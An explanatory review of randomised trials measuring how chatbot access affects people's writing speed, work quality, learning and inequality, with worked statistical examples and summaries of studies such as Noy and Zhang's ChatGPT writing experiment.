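# Experiments on people using AI chatbots: effects on work, learning and engagement

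## How do researchers test what a chatbot does to the people who use it?

LLM chat is a text conversation between a person and a large language model (LLM), a program trained to predict and generate text. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers have run experiments to test whether using such tools makes people write faster, learn more, stay in a course or change their opinions. They usually run randomised controlled trials, in which they randomly assign people to a treatment group that gets access to the chatbot or a control group that does not. Random assignment makes the groups similar, on average, in traits such as talent and enthusiasm, so a later difference between them is evidence of the chatbot's effect.

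The test scores that developers publish for their models don't measure a chatbot's effects on its users, because they describe a model working alone on complete, well-worded questions. A real user may leave out half the question, ignore a correct answer or catch a wrong one. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) measured how much this matters, using 396 questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that developers use to grade models. The researchers collected answers from GPT-4o and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b alone, from people alone, and from people chatting with one of the models. When the models had to reply with a single letter, a common way of scoring, their solo accuracy differed from the accuracy of people using them by 21 percentage points on average. When the models could answer freely, the difference fell to 10 points.

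The difference between the models was also smaller when people used them. When the models answered freely on their own, GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points, but people with GPT-4o beat people with Llama by only 9, or by 5 if they had first tried the question themselves. In mathematics, people with GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. Both models are well behind those of late 2026, so the sizes of these gaps will not carry over to newer models. The reason for the gaps probably still applies, since a person still has to ask the question and decide what to do with the reply.

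### The main designs

The simplest trial gives one group the chatbot and withholds it from another. Noy and Zhang's early experiment on writing with ChatGPT used this design. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers in July and August 2025. Of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews, 15 were randomised trials of this kind.

The measured effect of a chatbot depends a good deal on what the control group does. Its members may work unaided, use a search engine or follow their normal routine. A trial against a search engine measures the chatbot's advantage over searching, which may be much smaller than its advantage over working unaided. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations, advises researchers to justify their choice of control and to show control participants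 the same screen with the AI features switched off. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the effect of a tidier layout for an effect of the chatbot.

In other trials, researchers give everyone a chatbot but randomly assign which version each person gets. One group's chatbot might write the full answer while the other group's gives only hints. Because everything else stays the same, researchers can isolate the effect of that one feature. They cannot tell whether either version is better than having no chatbot unless they add a third group without one.

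Employers and schools often refuse to assign a new tool at random, but many introduce it in stages. Researchers can then use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time among people who have adopted the tool with the change among people who have not. Suppose one support office gets a chatbot in March and a second gets it in September. Between February and August, the number of cases each worker resolves per day rises from 20 to 26 in the first office and from 18 to 21 in the second. The estimated effect is the first office's increase of 6 minus the second's increase of 3, or 3 cases per worker per day. This method removes any fixed gap between the offices, such as the initial difference of two cases.

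The calculation assumes that the first office would also have improved by 3 without the chatbot, which nobody can check directly. Researchers look at whether the two offices followed similar trends before March, which helps but doesn't prove that they would have continued to do so. If the first office got the chatbot first because it had an ambitious new manager, the estimate includes the manager's effect as well. The problem is worse when individuals choose for themselves, because keen workers tend to adopt early. For this reason *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* reserves such methods for cases where randomising is infeasible. An employer who already plans to introduce the tool in stages can randomise the order, which turns the rollout into a trial. The researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed also suggested phased rollouts to avoid some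 of the difficulties of ordinary trials.

### From an average difference to an effect of use

In most trials, researchers can only offer people a chatbot, and many decline. Take-up is the share of people offered the chatbot who use it, and adopters are the people who do. The effect of the offer, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect, is the average difference in outcomes between everyone who got the offer and everyone who did not, whether or not they used the chatbot. The effect on adopters is the estimated effect of using the chatbot on people who use it because of the offer.

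An invented example shows how the effect of offering a chatbot relates to the effect of using it. A researcher recruits 1,000 people, offers a chatbot to a random 500, and gives everyone the same test. Of the 500 offered the chatbot, 200 (40%) use it. That group of 500 averages 62 points and the other 500 average 60, so the effect of the offer is 2 points per person, or 1,000 points in total. If the 300 who declined gained nothing from the offer, the whole gain came from the 200 users, an average of 5 points each. Dividing the effect of the offer by the share who used the chatbot gives the same result: 2 ÷ 0.40 = 5.

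The table illustrates the problem with simply comparing users with non-users. It includes numbers that no researcher would have in full, because nobody knows which members of the control group would have used the chatbot.

| Type of person | Share of each group | Average with the offer | Average without the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would use the chatbot | 40% | 68 | 63 |
| Would not use it | 60% | 58 | 58 |
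| Everyone | 100% | 62 | 60 |

Within the group that got the offer, users scored 10 points higher than non-users, which is twice the true effect. The other 5 points existed before the offer, because in this example the people who like to try new tools were also better at taking tests. Dividing by take-up avoids this error because it starts from a comparison of two randomly assigned groups.

The division assumes that the offer affects only those who use the tool. An invitation that also reminds people to study might break this assumption by raising the scores of those who never open the chatbot. If it gave each of the 300 non-users 1 point, they would account for 300 of the 1,000 extra points, and the effect on adopters would be 3.5 points instead of 5. The effect of the offer does not depend on this assumption, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*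 makes it the primary result and the effect on adopters a secondary check. The effect of the offer is more useful to a school deciding whether to buy licences, because it takes unused accounts into account, while the effect on adopters is more useful to a student deciding whether to use the chatbot.

Studies score people on different scales, so researchers often convert their results into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out scores are. If scores on the invented test have an SD of 10 points, the 2-point effect of the offer is 0.2 SD and the 5-point effect on adopters is 0.5 SD. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.2 SD moves a person from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile, and a gain of 0.5 SD to about the 69th. A weakness of this unit is that the size of an effect depends partly on how much the participants' scores vary. The same 2 points would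 be 0.4 SD in a class whose scores were half as spread out.

Expressing effects in SDs also helps researchers work out how large a trial must be. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed had 110 participants. With two equal groups and the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance, a trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a little over 0.5 SD and will often miss smaller ones. Detecting 0.2 SD as reliably takes about 390 people in each group. Low take-up shrinks the effect of the offer, so a trial needs more participants to detect it. If everyone in the invented example had used the chatbot, the effect of the offer would have been 0.5 SD, and about 63 people per group would have been enough.

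### How participants reach the chatbot

The simplest method is to send participants to a public chatbot site. Noy and Zhang, for example, had people sign up for ChatGPT in the middle of their study (described in Kim 2025, *How to Capture and Study Conversations Between Research Participants and ChatGPT*). Participants then use the real product, but the researcher can't directly observe them. Becker, de Jong and colleagues (2026) note in *Using customized, conversational AI agents in leadership and management research* that participants have to move between sites, and that the researcher has to obtain their chats and match them to the right survey answers. Commercial chatbots also give researchers little room to create different versions for an experiment.

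Alternatively, researchers can put a chat window inside the study itself and record every message. Some teams built their own, as in a trial of GPT-4 in an online coding class, but ready-made software now provides most of what they need. Kim's free website, GPT for Researchers, places a chat in a survey made with Qualtrics, a common survey platform, or opens it in a new browser tab. The researcher can cap the number of messages, write standing instructions for the model, and attach a fixed text to every message a participant sends. Simple Chat, described in *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (Bermudez Schettino, Dasmeh and Brinkmann, 2025), works with models from several companies and in any survey platform that can display one web page inside another. *surveychat*, an open-source program that assigns people at random to different chatbots, stores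 no conversations on its server, so researchers get a complete record only if participants copy their transcripts back into the survey.

Researchers can also give the chatbot a part to play. Behrend and Landers (2025), in *Participant Interactions with Artificial Intelligence*, introduce QUAIL, a program that links Qualtrics to the model behind ChatGPT. They describe five uses for language models in studies, including as an outside resource, a conversation partner and a "research confederate", the psychologist's term for someone who acts a role in an experiment. Becker and colleagues tried something close to the last of these. Their 172 participants wrote a social media post under an "AI leader" called Charlie, who rated the post and set a payment of up to 50 cents. Participants were randomly assigned a Charlie who spoke either in metaphors and contrasts, as charismatic leaders do, or in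 a neutral and logical style. Researchers can also change the chatbot's instructions halfway through a conversation with *DiSCoKit*, a toolkit by Banks, Stromer-Galley and colleagues (2026).

All this software adds conditions of its own, and waiting time is the one researchers have measured best. In a late 2026 version of their paper, Bermudez Schettino and colleagues timed Simple Chat with GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, using automated browsers in place of participants. When the reply appeared piece by piece as the model produced it, the median time to the first characters was 0.55 to 2.04 seconds, depending on the set-up. When the program waited for the whole reply before showing it, the median was 1.29 to 3.09 seconds. In the worst set-up, one reply in twenty took more than 20 seconds to begin.

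A delay of several seconds before a chatbot replies can alter a study's results. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, gave 240 people the same model, GPT-4o, and randomly assigned them to receive replies that began after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. On a seven-point scale, people rated the thoughtfulness of the replies 5.76 at 2 seconds, 6.09 at 9 seconds and 6.11 at 20. Of the 140 who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. The delay had no detectable effect on how many prompts people sent or how much they trusted the answers. The effect was small and limited to opinions of the replies, but researchers comparing a fast model with a slow one could easily mistake it for a difference in quality.

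The chat interface may also affect the results. Tan and colleagues blocked copying from the task description, so participants had to put the problem in their own words. Allowing copying might have led to different prompts and better answers. Bermudez Schettino and colleagues call it an open question whether people behave the same way in Simple Chat and in rival tools, and nobody has yet run the same experiment in both to find out.

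### Three threats to a trial

Contamination occurs when members of the control group use AI anyway, which usually makes the chatbot's effect look smaller than it is. If 50 of the 500 control participants in the invented example had used a chatbot on their own, the 2-point difference would come from only 30 percentage points of extra use, and the effect on adopters would be 6.7 points instead of 5. Online studies are especially vulnerable. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) examined how people recruited online use language models to answer survey questions. Paskov and colleagues note that as AI spreads through everyday software, it becomes harder to say what a control group without it should look like.

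Unequal dropout occurs when people leave one group more often than the other, or for different reasons, so the groups that remain are no longer alike. If struggling writers give up when they have no chatbot, the control group's average rises and the chatbot looks less useful than it was. Researchers can create the same problem by removing people after assigning them to groups. Tan and colleagues excluded 63 participants whose replies typically arrived over 20% later than planned. This rule allowed 0.4 seconds of extra delay in the 2-second group and 4 seconds in the 20-second group. The final groups had 79, 80 and 81 members, which is somewhat reassuring, though groups of equal size can still contain different kinds of people.

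In selective measurement, researchers see an outcome only for people who choose to provide it, for instance by sitting an optional exam, and the chatbot may change who does. Suppose 300 students in each group would sit the exam with or without the chatbot, and they average 70. If the chatbot encourages 60 weaker students to sit it too, and they average 52, the treatment group's average falls to 67 even though nobody has learned less. Researchers can guard against this by testing everyone, or by reporting the share who sat the exam as a separate result.

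## Does a chatbot make people faster and better at writing tasks?

In early 2023, professionals with access to ChatGPT finished short writing tasks about 40% faster than those without it, and their writing got higher grades. Noy and Zhang reported this in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and their experiment became a model for much of the later research. They released a working paper in March 2023 and published a revised version in *Science* that July. Some figures differ between the two versions, one of them by a lot.

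### How the experiment worked

Noy and Zhang, then doctoral students in economics at MIT, collected their data between 27 January and 21 February 2023. They recruited college-educated marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human resources professionals and managers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person did two writing tasks from their own occupation, designed to take 20 to 30 minutes. The tasks included a cover letter for a grant application, an email about a company reorganisation, and a plan for an analysis to decide which customers should get push notifications (Winn, 2023, *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks*). Most participants said they had done similar tasks in their jobs.

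Everyone did the first task before being randomly assigned to a group. The treatment group then signed up for ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, received some guidance on using it, and could use it on the second task if they found it helpful. The control group signed up for Overleaf, an online editor for scientific documents, so that both groups had to open an account. Fewer than 5% of the control group said they used Overleaf for the second task. Because everyone had already written one text, the researchers could measure each person's ability before offering anyone a chatbot, and compare how much each person improved.

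Participants earned a base payment of $10 plus bonuses for quality. According to the plan filed with the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics trials, the experiment also randomly assigned participants to one of three bonus schemes. In the first, 40% of participants earned $1 for each point on a seven-point grading scale. Another 40% earned the same plus $3 for a grade of 6 or 7. The remaining 20% earned $1 a point but had to spend exactly 15 minutes on each task.

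Three experienced professionals from the writer's own occupation graded each text without knowing who had access to ChatGPT. They agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.44 between the grades that two of them gave the same text, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Averaging makes the grades more reliable. By a standard formula, the average grade from three such graders would have a correlation of about 0.70 with the average from another three. The remaining disagreement makes the results less precise, but it doesn't favour either group of writers.

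In the working paper, 5% of the control group and 10% of the treatment group dropped out. To test how much this could affect the findings, the researchers used Lee bounds, which remove the best or worst results from the group with less dropout until both groups have lost the same share of people. The main results still held.

### How much time people saved and how much their grades rose

On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes on average, and the treatment group, which was offered ChatGPT, took 17. In the *Science* version, the average grades were 3.80 for the control group and 4.53 for the treatment group. At $1 a point, those averages come to a bonus of about 14 cents per minute for the control group and 27 cents for the treatment group.

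The table sets the two versions of the study side by side.

| Result | Working paper, March 2023 | *Science* version, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 444 | 453 |
| Dropout, control and treatment | 5% and 10% | 6% and 11% |
| Time saved | 10 minutes (37%) | 11 minutes (40%) |
| Rise in grades | 0.45 SD | 0.45 SD (18%) |
| Link between first and second grades, control and treatment | 0.49 and 0.25 | 0.41 and 0.14 |
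| Said they submitted ChatGPT's first output unedited | 68% | 33% |
| Rise in grades when everyone had 15 minutes | 0.39 SD | 0.33 SD |

The working paper came out 17 days after data collection ended. The researchers revised it after review, and the sample in the *Science* version has six more people in the control group and three more in the treatment group. The 10-minute saving is the difference between 27 and 17 minutes. The 11-minute saving is also consistent with comparing each person's change between the two tasks, since the treatment group was about half a minute slower on the first.

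The rise in grades looks different in the two abstracts mostly because the working paper's abstract gives it in SDs and the one in *Science* gives it as a percentage. An increase of 18% on the control group's 3.80 is about 0.7 points. The percentage is the weaker measure because it depends on where the scale starts. If the graders had used a scale of 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7, the same 0.7 points would have been an increase of about 24%.

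People saved about as much time when they could earn the extra $3 for a top grade, so the money apparently didn't persuade them to spend the saved minutes on better work. The 15-minute condition tested what they could write if they used the same time as the control group. Grades rose by a similar amount there, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only about 90 people were in this condition, too few to detect an effect of 0.4 SD reliably, and the two groups' grades had already differed slightly on the first task. The condition is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT improved what people could write in a fixed time.

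### Weaker writers gained more

In the control group, people who did well on the first task tended to do well on the second. The working paper reports a slope of 0.49, meaning that people who scored one point higher on the first task scored 0.49 points higher on the second, on average. In the treatment group the slope was 0.25, so the same one-point difference predicted a difference about half as large on the second task.

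The slopes and group averages give a rough estimate of what would happen to a weaker writer who scored 3 on the first task and a stronger writer who scored 5.

| Writer | First grade | Expected second grade without the offer | Expected second grade with the offer | Gain from the offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 3 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 0.9 |
| Stronger | 5 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| Gap between them | 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | |

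The gap in grades shrinks from 2 points to 1 even without ChatGPT. A grade of 5 partly reflects luck, such as a task that suited the writer or a generous grader, and luck doesn't usually repeat. The stronger writer's 4.8 with ChatGPT is below the earlier 5, but it is still an improvement on the 4.4 expected without ChatGPT. Time savings were much more even than grade gains, at about 10 minutes for people with low and high first grades alike.

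In the *Science* version, the links between people's grades on the two tasks are weaker (0.41 in the control group and 0.14 in the treatment group) because the researchers compared grades given by the same evaluator. A single evaluator's grades contain more random variation than an average of three, which weakens the link. The difference between the groups is about the same in both versions, at 0.27 in *Science* and 0.24 in the other. Later studies have found different patterns for weaker and stronger workers, depending on the job.

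Noy and Zhang also tested whether ChatGPT was most useful to people with good ideas who struggle to put them on paper. They compared people whose writing was weak relative to their other skills with people whose writing was relatively strong, and found no clear difference in how much their grades rose. Both groups said they would pay about 0.5% of their monthly salary for access to ChatGPT at work. People whose work got low grades overall gained the most.

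### ChatGPT did most of the writing

In the working paper, 68% of the treatment group said they had submitted ChatGPT's first output without editing it. The software also saved a copy of each text every minute, so the researchers could see when a large block of text appeared and how long the participant kept working. In the working paper's data, participants were active for about 3 minutes on average after pasting.

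In the *Science* version, the figure for unedited submissions is much lower, at 33%, and another 53% said they edited the text first. The change matters less than it seems to, because the editing was light. Those who said they edited were active for an average of 3.3 minutes after pasting, and most for no more than 2. When Noy and Zhang read the texts, they found mostly small changes, such as filling in a placeholder or moving a sentence.

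The editing also had no visible effect on quality. Texts by people who used ChatGPT got no higher grades on average than raw ChatGPT output that the researchers had sent to the same kind of graders. Among people who pasted text, those who stayed active longer afterwards did not get higher grades. This is only a correlation, and people may have worked longest on the worst drafts. The comparison with raw output doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that the participants added little.

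*A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"* (Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) re-examined a set of experiments on creative tasks and found something similar. In the one experiment where response time could be used as a rough measure of effort, people who spent longer with ChatGPT did not produce more creative answers (the correlation was -0.08, indistinguishable from zero).

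ChatGPT also changed how people divided their time. On the first task, they had spent about a quarter of their time brainstorming, half writing a rough draft and a quarter editing. With ChatGPT, the share spent drafting fell by more than half and the share spent editing more than doubled. That would mean over 8 minutes of editing in a 17-minute task, but the saved copies show only 3 minutes of activity after pasting. Some people may have counted reading the draft as editing, which the saved copies would not show. They may also have overestimated how much editing they did.

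The same pattern of use helps explain why grades became more equal, since grades depend much less on the writer if everyone submits text from the same model. Noy and Zhang concluded in the working paper that ChatGPT mostly replaced workers' effort and did little to complement their skills, which could reduce demand for such workers. In *Science*, however, they wrote that the same results also fit a tool that lets a worker complete more tasks, and that it was not obvious which interpretation was right.

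### Enjoyment, beliefs and later use at work

People enjoyed the second task more when they had ChatGPT, by about 0.5 SD in the *Science* version. They also felt slightly more capable, by about 0.2 SD, though this narrowly missed statistical significance. It is a little surprising that they did not feel less capable when the chatbot did most of the work. In comments at the end of the study, many said they liked discovering the tool, so some of the enjoyment probably came from novelty.

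Using ChatGPT raised people's concern that AI would replace workers in their occupation by 0.27 SD, and their optimism that it would make those workers more productive by 0.38 SD. Their overall view of future AI became more positive by about 0.2 SD. These effects had disappeared two weeks later, possibly because people in the control group had by then tried ChatGPT themselves or heard more about it.

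The effect on ChatGPT use lasted longer. Two weeks after the experiment, 34% of the treatment group and 18% of the control group said they had used ChatGPT in their job in the past week. After two months the figures were 42% and 27%. The gap stayed at about 15 percentage points, so a single introduction to the tool was still making a difference. This was possible because 68% of the treatment group had never used ChatGPT before the study. An introduction would presumably matter much less to workers who already know the tool.

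People rated ChatGPT's usefulness at 4.4 out of 5 in the experiment and 3.7 in their jobs two weeks later. About a third of those who were not using it said it was no use in their work, mostly because it lacked information about their company or customers. Another third or so didn't know about it or had no account, and the rest couldn't use it at work.

### What the experiment left out

The graders judged the texts as they would at work, but nobody systematically checked the facts in them. Noy and Zhang considered tasks that required accurate information but decided they would be either artificial or too expensive to grade. The omission favours ChatGPT, because GPT-3.5 often made things up and its users did not have to spend time finding the errors. Noy told Winn that people would save less time in real jobs, where they have to check facts and write their own prompts.

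The tasks were also unusually easy to give to a chatbot, because each came with complete written instructions that a participant could paste into ChatGPT and none required knowledge of a particular company. The bonuses rewarded good generic text and speed. An employee hoping for promotion may have reason to show effort or develop a personal style, and a chatbot helps less with either.

Even if the tasks favored ChatGPT, the published results understate how much it helped its users on them, because 10% to 20% of the control group used it too. About 80% of the treatment group used it, so the offer raised use by only 60 to 70 percentage points. Dividing the effect of the offer by that difference gives an effect on adopters of roughly 16 to 18 minutes saved and 0.64 to 0.75 SD in grades.

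### Later experiments on professional writing

GPT-3.5 is far behind the models of late 2026, and the closest later test suggests that better models affect the time saved more than the quality of the work. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers one of 13 language models or none. The tasks took 26 minutes on average, and experienced professionals again graded the work out of 7. Across all the models, grades rose from 3.32 to 3.91 (0.34 SD), an 18% increase, the same as in 2023. Base pay per minute of work rose by 81%.

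Grades rose by 0.82 points on analysis and writing tasks, but by only 0.27 points on tasks that required several steps in other software, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. The smaller rise was not statistically significant. Participants had only a text chat with limited access to tools, so that result is weak evidence about current AI agents, which can operate such software themselves.

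People finished about 8% faster with each year newer the model was, but the quality of their work did not improve. On the analysis and writing tasks, people with a chatbot scored about 4.3 on average, whether their model was weak or strong. The models working alone scored from about 3.3 to above 6, so people with a chatbot did better than the weakest models alone but much worse than the strongest.

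Merali argues that people can improve text only if it is slightly better than their own, and that they make much better text worse, bringing it closer to their own level. The grades alone don't prove this. Participants may have asked poorer questions than the researcher did, or used only parts of the replies. The pay scheme may also have contributed, because the quality bonus started at a grade of 5 and did not increase for higher grades, although the average grade was 4.3, so many participants had not reached the bonus. Participants fell short of the raw output in this experiment, whereas those in the 2023 experiment at least matched it.

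Better models did improve the quality of translations. In Merali's earlier experiment (2024), published under the same main title, 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks with one of 13 models or without any. A model trained with ten times as much computing power made them 12.3% faster and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations. Translators can compare each sentence with the original, which may help them recognise a good draft and leave it alone, but neither experiment tested this.

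In both of Merali's experiments, people used the chatbot as they liked. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) reports an experiment that added a planning stage before people wrote with AI, to make them think more. Those who had to plan spent 28 minutes on the first task, compared with 16 for the others, and their essays scored 0.089 higher on an average of seven criteria. Once the researchers accounted for the planning stage, time spent did not predict quality, so planning seems to have helped more than the extra minutes did. The gain was small for 12 more minutes of work. A language model did the main grading, and the researchers checked its scores against human grades for 107 essays.

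Mistakes matter more in patent drafting than in Noy and Zhang's writing tasks, because a well-written sentence with the wrong technical meaning can ruin an application. Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) ran a three-month trial of AI help with patent drafting, described in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* The trial included 133 lawyers at 11 US firms, and independent attorneys graded the drafts without knowing who had the AI tool (Nordqvist, *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, 2026). Access to the tool raised draft quality by 0.34 SD after 10 days and 0.38 SD after 90, so the benefit did not fade as lawyers got used to it. Only 91 of the lawyers completed the study. Google paid for the trial, and the firms already did patent work for the company. The tool was custom-made for patent drafting, so the results may not carry over to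 an ordinary chatbot.

Across occupations, studies find gains in speed more consistently than gains in quality. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) surveys controlled trials and describes clear benefits for speed but mixed effects on quality. Klier (2026), in *Faster, Higher, Stronger?*, found the same pattern in one experiment on 128 employees of a multinational industrial company. Those with generative AI worked faster on all three tasks. Their work was better when they had to present existing knowledge or create something new, and worse when they had to find information.

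## Who gains most from using a chatbot at work?

In Noy and Zhang's experiment, ChatGPT helped weak writers more than strong ones. Some experiments on other kinds of work have found the opposite, and in one of them the weaker participants did worse with a chatbot than without it. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) lists ten studies of AI tools in jobs ranging from legal work to taxi driving. The gap between stronger and weaker workers narrowed in seven of them and widened in the other three, which covered investment analysis, entrepreneurship and debating.

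### Two predictions

Chatbots could narrow the gap between weaker and stronger workers by supplying what the weaker ones lack. Someone who writes badly can hand in the chatbot's prose, while a good writer has less use for it. Or chatbots could widen the gap, because it takes skill to ask for the right thing, notice mistakes and pick out the useful part of a reply, and people who are good at a job may be better at all of that.

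The two predictions can be compared on a graph with people's starting ability along the bottom and their gain from the chatbot up the side. The line slopes down if chatbots narrow gaps and up if they widen them. An upward line may start below zero if bad advice leaves the least able people worse off than they would be without the chatbot. A flat line means that everyone gains equally, so the gap doesn't change.

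A line can also slope down because of the grading scale. Suppose a weak worker scores 4 out of 10, a strong one scores 8, and a chatbot improves each one's work enough to earn 4 more points. The weak worker rises to 8, but the strong one can only rise to 10. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 2 even though the chatbot helped both equally. Researchers can check for this ceiling by counting how many people got the top mark.

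### Adults with more and less education

Most workplace studies compare people who do the same job and were hired for similar abilities. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports on a more varied group of 1,174 Argentine adults, recruited between September and November 2025. The lower-education group was 520 people who had finished high school but completed less than half of any further degree, and the higher-education group was 654 people who had completed more than half of one.

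Participants received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. They had to use a short report to explain what had gone wrong and propose a solution. Good answers earned gift cards worth up to about $18. About half of the participants, chosen at random, could chat with GPT-4.1, which already had the report. GPT-5-mini graded the replies, with two thirds of the marks for content and one third for writing. Two students graded a tenth of the replies, and their marks were very close to the model's.

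| Result | Lower education | Higher education | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without the chatbot | 0 SD | 0.55 SD | 0.55 SD |
| Score with the chatbot | 1.24 SD | 1.38 SD | 0.14 SD |
| Found the root cause without the chatbot | 50% | 65% | 15 points |
| Found the root cause with the chatbot | 84% | 88% | 4 points |
| Unaided follow-up, no chatbot earlier | 0 SD | 0.30 SD | 0.30 SD |
| Unaided follow-up, chatbot earlier | 0.17 SD | 0.37 SD | 0.20 SD |

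Access to the chatbot closed about three quarters of the gap in scores between the lower- and higher-education groups, and the remaining 0.14 SD was not statistically significant. The maximum score probably explains little of this narrowing, because most people scored well below it even with the chatbot. The maximum may still hide some of the higher-education group's gain, since 21% of that group scored between 9.75 and 10 with the chatbot, compared with 13% of the lower-education group.

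People with more education and people with less used the chatbot about equally, sending almost three messages each on average. Those with more education gave it more detailed instructions, and those with less were 10 percentage points more likely to paste its entire text. Cruces and colleagues think such differences help explain why some of the gap between the groups remained, though these are only correlations.

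Straight after the task, everyone answered three questions about the same business problem without the chatbot. In the lower-education group, people who had used the chatbot earlier did 0.17 SD better than those who hadn't. The higher-education group's gain of 0.07 SD was not significant. The education gap was somewhat smaller among people who had been given the chatbot, but the reduction could easily be due to chance. The questions mostly tested what people remembered about one case a few minutes later, so the results don't show whether anyone got better at diagnosing business problems.

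Spending longer on the task seems to have helped people in the follow-up. Among people who asked the chatbot for a lot of help, those who spent longer than the median time on the task scored 0.73 SD in the follow-up, and those who spent less scored 0.07 SD. The two groups scored almost the same on the main task. People chose how long to spend, so those who spent longer may have done better in the follow-up because they were more motivated and paid more attention.

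### Tasks beyond people's training

Chatbots might also narrow the gap between people trained for a kind of work and people without that training. *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, by Brosch, Langer and colleagues, tested this with 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools. Apprentices were randomly assigned to have either ChatGPT or no internet access, which is also the rule in their exams. The trial's registration, *New Technologies and Productivity* (2025), lists GPT-4o and GPT-5 as the models and October to December 2025 as the dates.

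Each apprentice did one task from the curriculum and two harder tasks that went beyond it and resembled the work of software engineers or IT infrastructure architects. Access to ChatGPT raised apprentices' scores on the two harder tasks by 26 to 31 percentage points. The gains across all three tasks ranged from 26 to 44 points, roughly doubling performance. Part of the improvement came from apprentices who would otherwise have submitted nothing. After each task, apprentices answered comprehension questions without AI. Those who had used ChatGPT did no worse on these than the control group, and on several tasks they did better. The gains would probably have been smaller if the control group could have searched the web.

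Apprentices' earlier schooling made no systematic difference to how much they gained. Those who rated their own AI literacy above the median generally gained more, mostly because of their ability to use AI rather than their knowledge of how it works. The simple graph doesn't show this, because skill with a chatbot is different from skill at the job. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) found something similar when people taught themselves a technical subject with or without a language model. The ability to get good answers from the model and check them predicted who gained from it, but grades and prior knowledge did not. People who lacked that ability gained little or even did worse with the model. Neither experiment randomly assigned skill with AI, so the skilled users may have differed in other ways.

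In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues compared people working outside their field with experts. In March and April 2024, 573 employees of Boston Consulting Group (BCG) began the experiment and 487 completed it. The treatment group got a short training session and access to GPT-4 through ChatGPT. The control group got training in using Google and sites such as Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. Each person did two of three 90-minute tasks: cleaning data with code, judging statistical analyses, and building a model to predict football results. The researchers designed the tasks with OpenAI so that ChatGPT would fail if people simply let it answer. As a benchmark, 44 of BCG's data scientists did the same tasks without AI.

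| Task | Control group's distance below the experts | ChatGPT group's distance below the experts | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 points | 14 points | 78% |
| Statistics | 32 points | 12 points | 63% |
| Prediction | 43 points | 26 points | 40% |

An early version of the paper counted coding as a tie because the experts' average was within the margin of error. The latest version, *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, rejects the idea that consultants with ChatGPT performed as well as experts. The comparison may also understate the experts' lead, because they were not allowed to use ChatGPT.

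Consultants who could already code gained 16 points on the statistics task, less than the overall average of 20. On coding they gained about as much as everyone else (51 points against 49). On prediction they gained 27 points, above the average of 17. The prediction task was the most open-ended, because people had to choose their own method. There were few experienced coders, so the difference may be due to chance, but existing skill may help more when the user has more to decide.

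Afterwards everyone answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, such as the probability of getting three heads in a row. The ChatGPT group did no better than the control group. Wiles and colleagues point out that people usually need repeated practice to acquire a skill, and these consultants had a single session under time pressure. People can also get working code from a chatbot without understanding it. But five questions are a small test, and the control group had worked on the same problems with other learning materials. The ChatGPT group may therefore have learned something, though there is no sign that they learned more than the control group.

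The patent trial by Autor and colleagues suggests that existing expertise affects who learns. As Brosch and colleagues summarise it, junior lawyers improved most while they had the AI tool, but only senior lawyers did better afterwards, when they worked without it.

### Advice for small businesses in Kenya

The clearest evidence of a widening gap comes from an experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024). In 2023, the researchers gave a random half of the owners a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp and the other half business guides, which almost nobody seems to have used. They then tracked revenue and profits for about two months.

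Otis and colleagues found no detectable effect on average. According to the journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, businesses that had started below the median did nearly 10% worse because of the AI adviser, while those above it may have done over 15% better. The loss is more certain than the gain, because only the loss was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for having tested several effects.

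Owners of stronger businesses did not seem to ask better questions than owners of weaker ones. Both groups typically sent about nine messages, on similar topics, and received similar advice. The researchers trained a program to tell from the messages whether an owner's business was strong or weak, and it was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing.

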